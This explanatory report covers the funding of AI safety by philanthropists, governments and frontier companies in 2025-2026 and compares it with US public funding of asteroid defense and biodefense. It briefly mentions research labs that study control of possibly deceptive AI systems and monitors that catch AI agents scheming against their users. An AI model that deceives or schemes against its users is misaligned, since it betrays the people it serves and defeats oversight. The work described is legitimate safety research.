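# Who pays for AI safety, and how governments fund protection against other catastrophes

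## Why does it matter who pays to prevent a catastrophe?

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. It includes research on how the systems behave, tests, technical standards and oversight. Most of the money for it comes from a small number of philanthropists and from frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments pay for most of the work against some other rare and very large disasters, including biodefense, nuclear security and asteroid defense, which means finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them.

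A funding structure consists of who pays for a kind of work, through what legal or financial instrument, and who decides how to use the money. A laboratory that depends on a yearly contract from the company it inspects has more reason to be careful about what it publishes than one with the same budget under a ten-year public grant. A more basic problem than the choice of payer is that protection against a catastrophe is hard to sell to anybody.

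### Protection as a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut out the people who did not pay. National defense is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that the definition has little to do with whether a government produces the good, so a company or a donor can supply one too. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Public Goods and the Tragedy of the Commons* uses the example of asteroid deflection. Even if everyone believed in the danger, there would probably never be a market for deflection, because it would protect people whether or not they paid.

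The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the free-rider problem with two people, Bob and Sally, and a project that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by not paying whether Sally pays (he gains 100 instead of 25) or not (he gains nothing instead of losing 50). The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they gain nothing, although both would have preferred to share the cost. This is the usual argument for taxation. Adam Smith made the state responsible for public works whose profit could never repay a private builder. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody would build lighthouses out of personal interest without a compulsory levy, since no one can make passing ships pay a toll.

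Compulsory taxes prevent free riding, but the government still has to decide how much to collect. To set the right tax, it would have to know how much each citizen values the protection, and citizens who expect to be taxed according to their answer have a reason to understate it. A government can therefore spend too much or too little on worthwhile protection for decades.

Catastrophes also differ in how many parties must help prevent them. In the early 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished "summation" goods, which depend on everyone's combined effort, from "best-shot" goods, which one party can supply alone. The Richmond Fed, a regional part of the US central bank, classes cuts in greenhouse gases as a summation good and asteroid defense as a best-shot good, since one successful interception protects everyone. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* applies a similar distinction to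 countries and also treats asteroid defense as something one nation could provide alone.

AI safety seems to contain both sorts of problem. Once published, a reliable method for detecting dangerous behavior in a model can serve every developer, so one generous payer may be enough. Holding back a dangerous system protects people only if every developer capable of building it also holds back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* draws a similar distinction between contributing resources and accepting a constraint. Money buys research much more easily than restraint. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* counts existential risk mitigation, meaning work against threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, among the goods that the world supplies only in part or not at all.

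### Why the maker of a risk underspends

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system has an owner who could pay to make it safe. But the owner may spend too little on safety because some of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. This is an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that reaches neighbors who never bought the factory's products.

Suppose a company's product carries a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The company would bear $5 billion of that loss in compensation, lost customers and damaged property, and everyone else would bear the rest. Should the company spend $200 million to remove the risk entirely?

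- For society, the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion. Spending $200 million to avoid it leaves society $800 million better off on average.
- For the company, the expected loss is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. Spending $200 million to avoid it leaves the company $150 million worse off on average.

So a company that cares only about its own profit declines, even though it fully understands the danger. It would break even on the purchase only if it bore 20% of the loss. The figures are invented, but the gap between the two sums appears wherever a company or person who creates a risk bears only part of the harm.

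The argument predicts that companies will spend too little on safety, but not necessarily nothing. If the same company could remove half of the risk for $10 million, it would, because that would save it $25 million. Evidence that AI companies spend substantial amounts on safety is therefore compatible with the argument. Evidence that they also pay for the expensive measures that mostly benefit strangers would count against it.

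Real cases are less clear than the example because nobody knows the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, adds that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also argued that companies have less reason to invest because they pay for precautions now, while the benefits come later, if at all. It acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The argument that AI companies spend too little on safety therefore rests on economic theory and experience in other industries, which give good reason to suspect underspending but don't show how large it is.

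### What can narrow the gap

Liability is the most direct remedy. If courts made the company in the example pay the full $100 billion, its expected loss would equal society's, and it would take the precaution. But a company can't pay more than it has, and lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" when its assets are too small to compensate its victims. If the company had $15 billion in assets, its expected loss would be only $150 million even if it were fully liable, which is less than the $200 million that the precaution costs.

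A company will not voluntarily insure itself against damages it could never pay, which is why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance. If the insurer prices the risk correctly, the premiums spread the expected loss over the years before any accident. The paper points to strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in environmental liability, and to evidence that insurance mandates can improve outcomes there. A frontier AI company is far richer than a small drilling firm and could survive bigger claims, but the losses that worry people in AI safety are also far bigger, and at the extreme no company's assets would matter. Victims would also have to show whose system did the damage, which can be hard to trace.

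*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful about liability. It argues that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure, so safety also serves the developer's commercial interest. That seems right for record-keeping, which is fairly cheap. But the argument depends on developers fearing lawsuits, and a developer that expects to pay 5% of the damage has much less to fear than one that expects to pay for all of it.

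Customers may also pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of a market in which one AI provider sells access to several competing businesses. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies suffer the embarrassment and the provider does not, at least directly. The game runs in four steps:

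1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safe.
2. Each business bargains separately with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each business decides how much extra safety training to buy for its own use.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

Businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even though accidents don't harm its own reputation. Competition among the businesses increases safety further, because a business whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes takes sales from its rivals. As a result, the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit.

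The provider can still invest too little, because its work improves the product for every business but it captures only part of the gain in each negotiation. The businesses would sometimes be willing to pay for more as a group, but one-to-one bargaining gives them no way to do so. This is the same problem Bob and Sally had, now in a commercial market. In the model, a minimum safety standard never lowers total investment, though a strict one can drive the provider out of the market, and a public subsidy to the provider could help at a cost to the taxpayer.

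Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, so its results don't settle who should pay to prevent them. A travel agency will notice if its chatbot gives bad advice every week. It has no comparable way to notice a small chance of a disaster that has never happened, and most of the victims would not be its customers. Competition among the buyers of AI can make it safer, but competition among developers can make it less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those who put speed first, and that countries may face the same choice between safety and speed if they think others are not taking similar measures.

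### Three payers and three tests

Three kinds of payer can make up the difference. Companies pay from their revenue or their investors' money, and they control access to the systems that safety researchers need to study. Philanthropists, whether individuals or foundations, can fund work that no customer will buy, but they are not obliged to continue. Governments can tax everyone who benefits, but safety then competes with hospitals, roads and armies for the same money. Motives also vary within each group, so some company leaders will spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, and some ministers will spend less than their voters would want.

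Three tests help in comparing these payers:

- **Independence** is the freedom to choose questions, reach unwelcome findings and publish them without losing funding or access. Access belongs in the definition because a tester with a secure grant from elsewhere can still lose the use of the model that it tests.
- **Stability** is how predictable funding is from one year to the next.
- **Adequacy** is whether the necessary tasks are getting done at the necessary scale, whoever pays. In the $100 billion example, any precaution that removes the risk for less than $1 billion is worth buying, and a funding structure that leaves it unbought is inadequate.

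The same feature can help a payer on one test and hurt it on another. A research institute with a ten-year commitment from a single rich funder can hire people and plan long experiments, so its funding is stable, but it has no one to turn to if it offends that funder, so its independence is weak. If five funders each paid a fifth, the institute could lose one and keep going, but it would spend much of its time on renewals and never quite know next year's total. An endowment can provide both independence and stability, but at a 4% annual payout, an income of $10 million a year requires $250 million at the start. An institute that refuses all company money may keep its independence but be too small, or too far from the newest models, to do the necessary work.

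### How governments commit money

The stability of a public program's funding depends heavily on budget law. The United States finances most agency programs in two steps (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, Congressional Research Service). An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and may set a ceiling on its funding, but it provides no money. An appropriation is the law that provides the money, normally for one year. Congress can authorize $50 million for a new testing office and then appropriate nothing, so an "authorized" sum is a poor guide to what the office will be able to spend.

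House rules since 1837 and Senate rules since 1850 have called for Congress to authorize a program before appropriating money for it, but the Constitution does not require this order. Congress can therefore keep funding a program after its authorization expires. Members can raise a procedural objection to an appropriation above the authorized ceiling, but it is still valid if it becomes law.

When Congress has not finished its 12 annual appropriations acts by October 1, the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running largely at the previous year's level. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) reports that Congress has needed at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977, and that programs have spent an average of 118 days on stopgap money before the year's process was complete.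 The law typically gives each account its previous annual total, prorated for the days the stopgap covers. An office that had $10 million last year and hopes for $30 million this year gets about $2 million for a 72-day stopgap. It generally cannot start new activities unless Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly. If the stopgap runs out without new funding, the affected programs may have to shut down.

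Fiscal 2027 has followed the pattern. As of November 30, 2026, none of the 12 acts had become law, and the current stopgap was due to expire on December 11, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The White House budget office had by then sent Congress a list of anomalies for another stopgap, lasting to March 31, 2027, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a note from the law firm Akin. Congress could also pass a stopgap for the whole year. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) notes that this would end the run of deadlines but would keep new programs and funding increases from taking effect without specific exceptions. An established program could tolerate that, but a young one that needs to grow would be left with a stable but inadequate budget.

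The United Kingdom plans further ahead. In a spending review, the Treasury caps each government department's spending for several years. The UK government's *What is a Spending Review?* describes the current policy, under which a review every two years sets day-to-day budgets for three years and capital investment budgets for five. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets to 2028-29 and capital budgets to 2029-30.

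These settlements are firmer than a yearly appropriation, but governments do reopen them. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Spending review 2025* notes that this nearly always happens, and that the changes are almost always upward. But in his first Budget, in autumn 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, asked departments to cut their capital budgets by 1% each between 2027-28 and 2029-30 to help pay for defense, as LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts* reported. The Treasury's limit also applies to the department as a whole, so a small safety unit inside a large department can lose money in a year when the department's total does not change.

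## Who pays for AI safety today, and how much?

Philanthropists expect to commit well over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, most of it from one married couple. The US and UK governments' AI testing institutes have a combined budget of roughly $90 million a year. The frontier AI companies may spend more than either group, but nobody has published an audited total, and the companies disclose too little for outsiders to calculate one.

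These totals depend on what counts as safety. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that investors have put $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence, more than four times the highest estimate of philanthropic giving for 2026. The company's only planned product is a safe superintelligent system. Most of the $8 billion probably doesn't belong in a count of safety funding, because the company is also building the system it hopes to make safe.

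### Philanthropists

The fullest public list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where people propose projects and donors fund them. Manifund revises the bulletin regularly. The November 1, 2026 edition covers 13 funders, which together gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses from public information, and their quality varies a great deal between funders.

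Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for most of both sums. It finds and manages grants, mainly with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over $200 million came from other donors in 2025, out of a total that Manifund puts at over $1 billion. Both figures cover all causes, including global health and animal welfare.

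Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $409 million, the sum of the published grants from its AI fund ($324 million) and its fund for global catastrophic risks more generally ($85 million). Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations), more than double the year before. Part of the difference is that the general fund can pay for work on other dangers. The published list is also incomplete. It omits a $160 million grant, Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety, to Resolution, a new organization that does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). By the autumn the list showed about $287 million from the two funds for all of 2026, but Coefficient says it committed $352 million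 in August alone.

Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That total seems to exclude pandemic work, because Coefficient reports its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far this year. A Coefficient grantmaker also wrote in the spring, in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that the organization expected about $1 billion of AI grantmaking from Good Ventures alone, plus more from donors it advises. Manifund's profile describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics, but that seems to be wrong or out of date.

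The $1 billion counts commitments, and several of the largest last for years, so it is still not the amount grantees will spend in 2026. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be deceptive, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. If Coefficient pays in equal yearly installments, the two groups would receive about $58 million of that $138 million in the first year. Kairos, which trains newcomers to the field, has announced another $50 million from Coefficient over two years.

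The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the second-largest entry, at $250 million, and the least certain. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) lists $40.5 million of that for 208 community groups, which explains why Manifund records no AI safety funding from it in 2025.

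In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides this work into four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the safety of models is clearly AI safety as defined here, although advanced AI could make pandemics and cyberattacks worse. As of November 1 the foundation had not published a list of the grants, so outsiders can't tell how much went to each area. Manifund extrapolated its $250 million estimate from the $130 million and the foundation's plan to invest over $1 billion across all its programs within a year.

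Manifund cites an Inside Philanthropy report that the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all programs by late September but had paid out nearly $200 million. It could give much more, since selling 1% of its stake would raise about $1.7 billion, slightly more than Manifund expects from the other 12 funders combined in 2026.

Three more funders appear in the bulletin at $100 million or more for 2026, and each of those figures needs a caveat:

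- Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The $200 million for 2026 was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, and its later statements say only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger".
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its areas. These include animal welfare and democracy, so the AI part must be smaller.
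- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. A job posting in August said that it had raised over $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million. That is money coming in. Its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027.

The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is firmer because the fund publishes each recommended grant. Its main 2026 round recommended about $63 million for 114 organizations, and the fund expects to distribute about $64 million. Most of this money goes to work on AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supplied $34 million and Moskovitz supplied the other $29 million. So Moskovitz pays for AI safety through at least two channels, and different people choose the grants in each.

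Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. Manifund guesses that it will give $20 million in 2026, but by November 1 the foundation had not announced the winners of any of its three 2026 calls. Two multi-donor funds are larger. Lightcone Commons, which began in July, expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which specializes in urgent gaps, may give about $40 million. The other four funders in the bulletin total about $33 million.

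### Why $1.85 billion is too high

Adding up every funder's grants can count the same money twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund that passes it on to a laboratory, the laboratory receives $10 million but the grants add up to $20 million. Coefficient, for example, granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants itself, and both appear in the bulletin. Manifund thinks these overlaps don't change the overall picture much, and the figures support this. Five of the smaller funders (Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund) pass on money from others. Even if all their money also appeared elsewhere in the table, removing the duplicates would lower the total by $108 million, or about 6%.

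Longview's entry matters more, because most of its $200 million belongs to donors it advises and could also be counted in another funder's figures. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million may go largely to problems other than AI safety. Without these two entries, the total drops to about $1.4 billion, of which Coefficient would supply about 70%. Excluding Macroscopic's spending on animals and democracy, and the parts of multi-year grants that fall after 2026, would lower it further. A reasonable estimate is that philanthropists will commit $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion to AI safety in 2026, and that grantees will spend noticeably less than that within the year.

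The bulletin's totals also leave out donors who give privately, including clients of Coefficient who don't use a named fund, and a few smaller foundations, such as the Future of Life Institute, which made about $7 million in grants in 2025. These omissions are unlikely to offset the overstatement, but nobody has a way to check.

Counting from the recipients' side would not solve the problem, since one laboratory often has many funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, secured over $30 million in 2025. Its main supporters were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank), and a fund backed by AI companies. Adding FAR.AI's total to those of its funders would count the same dollars twice.

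### Governments

Public funding is much smaller, and part of it is easier to trace through budget documents. The US testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISSI, according to an April letter to House appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

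ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, also puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year and compares it with the UK institute's, which is about eight times as large. Redwood Research, a private laboratory, will receive a grant worth more than $35 million a year from one donor, Coefficient, which is over three times what the US government gives its testing center.

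The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) oversees, has a planned budget of £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million (about $80 million, at $1.33 to the pound) for each of the four years after that (DSIT, 2025). The department treats these figures as a guide, since it may move money between years and programs. It describes the allocation as enough to maintain current operations, so the plan has no room for growth, even though the systems that the institute tests are changing quickly.

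Other public programs pay for AI safety research without being testing institutes:

- AI Forge is a joint program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and the National Science Foundation. It funds university work on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them reliable. Awards are about $1.5 million for one year, so seven of them would cost more than CAISSI's annual allocation.
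- The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research in many fields, has a planned budget of £184 million for 2025-26 and £220 million for 2026-27. DSIT doesn't separate out the AI safety part. One example of it is a call for research on the safety of many AI systems interacting, in which ARIA, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and two other funders together offered up to $10 million.
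- UK AISI's Alignment Project is a pooled fund, meaning that several donors put in money and one set of rules governs the grants. It has over £27 million. The backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but they have not published how much each one gave, so the government's own share isn't clear.

The $90 million for the US and UK institutes leaves out public spending by the European Union's AI Office and the safety institutes of Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but it is probably the right order of magnitude for the world total. Even if each of those five bodies had as much as UK AISI, a generous assumption, all seven together would have about $490 million a year, half of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026.

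### Companies

Company spending is the hardest to measure, partly because the same work often serves both safety and sales. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model less likely to help with a crime and also more pleasant to use, so a company could book the cost as safety, product development, or some of each. Safety work also uses the same engineers and computers as the company's other work. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no figure.

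Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the best recent look inside a frontier company's accounts. Anthropic filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 in order to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Safety research is part of that sum, along with work on making the models more capable. Anthropic treats compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

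At the first-half pace, Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use would cost about $11.9 billion over a full year. If 1% of that were for safety, Anthropic would be spending about $119 million on safety compute, well above the combined budgets of CAISI and UK AISI. At 5% it would be spending nearly $600 million, and at a little over 8% it would match the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit. These percentages are hypothetical, and salaries would be an additional cost. Payers can't be ranked without better disclosure, because a plausible change in this one unknown percentage would move Anthropic from a middling payer to the largest in the field.

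Company documents give some hints about priorities, but they don't establish how much companies spend on safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company has a motive to do that in a document for investors, who might pay less for its shares if they expected such costs. The wording is therefore weak evidence of whether actual spending is high or low.

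Money that companies give to outsiders is easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Manifund reports that the fund has announced no grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Mercor, whose platform connects AI developers with human experts, has committed $5 million to safety research.

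Two far larger pledges came in the autumn of 2026. On October 13 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, promised computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would be $50 million a year if Nvidia spreads it evenly, nearly two-thirds of UK AISI's budget. But the valuation is Nvidia's own, and the computing time probably costs the company less to provide than it would cost a university to buy. Universities also can't use it to hire anyone.

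In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to protecting critical services from cyberattacks, beginning in the United States (*OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, The Straits Times, 2026). The commitment includes AI tools, training and technical help, and some of its value may be access to OpenAI's own products. It counts as AI safety under a broad definition, because attackers increasingly use AI, but under a narrow one it is mostly ordinary computer security. Counting the full $1 billion would raise the year's philanthropic total by more than half.

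### The figures side by side

The government rows use financial years, which begin in April in the UK and October in the US, and the other rows use calendar years. Adding up the 2025 or 2026 column would not give a meaningful total, because the figures mix forecasts, multi-year promises, budgets and equipment.

| Payer | 2025 | 2026 | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million in listed grants; $351 million by its own count | Over $1 billion | Manifund; Coefficient Giving | Good for 2025; 2026 is a forecast and includes multi-year commitments |
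| OpenAI Foundation | None for AI safety | $250 million | Manifund; Zaremba | Poor: a guess that covers several causes, with no published grant list |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Manifund | Poor for 2026: a withdrawn target that may overlap with other rows |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Manifund | Fair: the 2026 figure includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | About $100 million | Manifund | Fair: a plan for money raised, not granted |
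| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Manifund | Good: published grants, though a few may change |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet operating | About $45 million | Manifund | Fair: the fund's own estimate; some donors also appear above |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Manifund | Fair: partly from private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund | Good for 2025; 2026 is a guess |
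| Four smaller funders | About $7 million | About $33 million | Manifund | Fair: partly extrapolated, with some double counting |
| US government: CAISSI | Not compared | $10 million | ARI; ABC News | Good: an appropriation |
| US government: AI Forge | Not compared | About $1.5 million per award | Manifund | Gives the size of an award, not of the program |
| UK government: UK AISI | £66 million | £60 million | DSIT | Good: a plan, not actual spending |
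| UK government: ARIA | £184 million for all fields | £220 million for all fields | DSIT | Upper limit only: AI safety is an unknown part |
| Frontier AI companies, internal work | Unknown | Unknown | Tom's Hardware, for Anthropic's compute | No audited total |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | No new grants by November 1 | Frontier Model Forum; Manifund | Good, but small |
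| Mercor | None listed | $5 million | Manifund | Fair: a pledge with no stated period |
| Nvidia | None listed | $250 million of compute over five years | Manifund | Fair: a pledge in kind at the company's own valuation |
| OpenAI, cyberdefense | None listed | $1 billion pledge | The Straits Times | Counts only on a broad definition of safety |

### Money that has not arrived

Much larger sums may follow, because shareholders in AI companies are promising to give their shares away. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would donate 5% of the company to a new public-benefit fund, and its seven founders pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 19 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, so 5% would be worth about $75 billion. The fund has no detailed plan. Its stated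 possible uses include helping workers displaced by AI, perhaps through direct payments, and it is unclear how much will go to safety.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of giving to two stock market listings. A listing lets shareholders sell, usually after a waiting period, so donors whose wealth is in shares can give cash. One of the two has now happened, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says his company's will not come this year.

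The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has criticized Anthropic's listing, claims in its newsletter *AISN #86* that Anthropic's leadership is already "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field. The figures for 2025 and 2026 don't support this. Good Ventures is by far the largest identifiable source, Tallinn and the Schmidts are separate donors, and Astralis refuses money from AI companies' employees. The claim could become more accurate if the founders keep their pledge and give to AI safety.

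More money would not immediately lead to more research. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient grantmaker expected each new colleague to move more than $30 million in their first year, and warned that without enough staff the money would often sit in an account for another year. One commenter found this hard to believe and named five organizations that could each use another $10 million immediately. The grantmaker replied that some groups were deliberately looking for other donors, that some of the extra spending would be useful but not useful enough, and that other groups were waiting for Coefficient's staff to review them.

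## How do governments fund asteroid defense, biodefense and nuclear security?

The US government pays for all three mainly through annual appropriations, so they depend on the same process that had not settled fiscal 2027 funding by the end of November. For asteroid defense, NASA commissions a telescope. For biodefense, health officials promise to buy drugs that hardly anyone else would buy. For nuclear security, the Energy Department and the Pentagon pay for ongoing work, such as keeping bomb material away from smugglers.

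These programs belong to mission agencies. A mission agency is a public body, or an office within one, that has its own budget line and a legal duty to reduce a specific risk. The budget line lets outsiders look up roughly how much Congress provided and ask what it achieved. Outsiders cannot do this for a frontier AI company's safety spending.

### Asteroid defense

NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office manages the search for asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, and it coordinates warnings and plans for deflecting them. Its largest project is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for near-Earth objects (NEOs), which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Infrared lets it detect the heat of dark asteroids that reflect little visible light. The Space Review puts the mission's cost at $1.2 billion. NASA must launch the telescope by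 June 2028, though it could be ready in the fall of 2027.

Congress set NASA's main priority for asteroid defense in 2005, when it ordered the agency to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects that are 140 meters or more across. The goal is unusually easy to check because it specifies a size and a percentage. Two decades later, NASA still hasn't reached it. Lack of money is a likely reason, since setting a goal in law doesn't fund a spacecraft. NASA confirmed a budget for NEO Surveyor, a spacecraft designed for the search, only in 2022, about 17 years after the order. NASA's science chief, Nicky Fox, has since told a hearing that the project was on schedule and within that budget.

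NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory manages the mission, and aerospace companies build the hardware under contract. The companies earn money by delivering a working telescope, whatever it finds. The results have no commercial customer and go to governments, astronomers and the public.

Planetary defense is one line within NASA's planetary science budget, which is part of the agency's science budget. For fiscal 2026, NASA (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defense, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. It projected $346.3 million for 2027 and then only $81 million for 2028, as most of the spending on the telescope ends. Everything else in the line comes to about $40 million a year. The planetary defense budget therefore looks large now mostly because NEO Surveyor is in its most expensive years, and a steep fall after its launch would not mean that Congress had lost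 interest.

Congress gave planetary science as a whole $2.54 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Villafranca (2026) in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, a summary for the American Geophysical Union. The White House had asked for $1.89 billion. The summary has no separate figure for planetary defense.

For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46%. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 science missions that would probably end. He identified them by comparing the request with earlier budgets, because it left most of them out. The request kept funding for NEO Surveyor, the Roman Space Telescope and Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan. Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, points out that all three are close to launch, so NEO Surveyor's funding may not be a sign that officials treat planetary defense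 differently from other science.

House appropriators recommended $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, a planetary defense telescope, and $423.9 million for Dragonfly, a mission to study another world, in the same bill. They would give NASA science $6 billion, well above the $3.9 billion the White House wanted but below the $7.25 billion for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $24.9 billion for NASA overall and doesn't mention planetary defense. NEO Surveyor therefore competes with science missions for money each year, and appropriators who want to give one mission more have to take the money from others.

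### Biodefense

Drug companies already know how to develop and sell medicines, so the government doesn't need to build a biodefense industry from nothing. But almost nobody buys an anthrax treatment in an ordinary year, so a company that developed one with its own money would probably never earn that money back.

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, deals with this by paying for development and then acting as the customer. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) supports the later and more expensive stages of developing vaccines, drugs and tests, which officials call medical countermeasures. BARDA also runs Project BioShield, a separate fund for finishing and buying them. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) describes how a product moves through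 the system:

1. The Department of Homeland Security decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents count as material threats to the country. There are currently 17.
2. A group of federal agencies, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, ranks the countermeasures that the country needs against them.
3. BARDA signs development contracts with companies and shares the cost and the risk of failure.
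4. If a product looks promising, Project BioShield pays for the last stage of development, for the work needed to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and for a first purchase.
5. The product goes into the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of emergency medical supplies, or the manufacturer stores it on the government's behalf.
6. The stockpile's managers replace the product when it expires, if their budget allows.

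ASPR calls the Project BioShield purchases a "market guarantee". To see why a company might need one, suppose a treatment costs $200 million to develop and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, making a million courses costs another $100 million. Without a buyer, the company would lose its $200 million even if the treatment worked, so it would not start developing it.

Now suppose the government promises to pay $600 million for the million courses if the treatment works. Success would leave the company with $500 million after manufacturing. A 50% chance of that is worth $250 million on average, which is $50 million more than development costs. The company starts work, even though it still expects no other customers.

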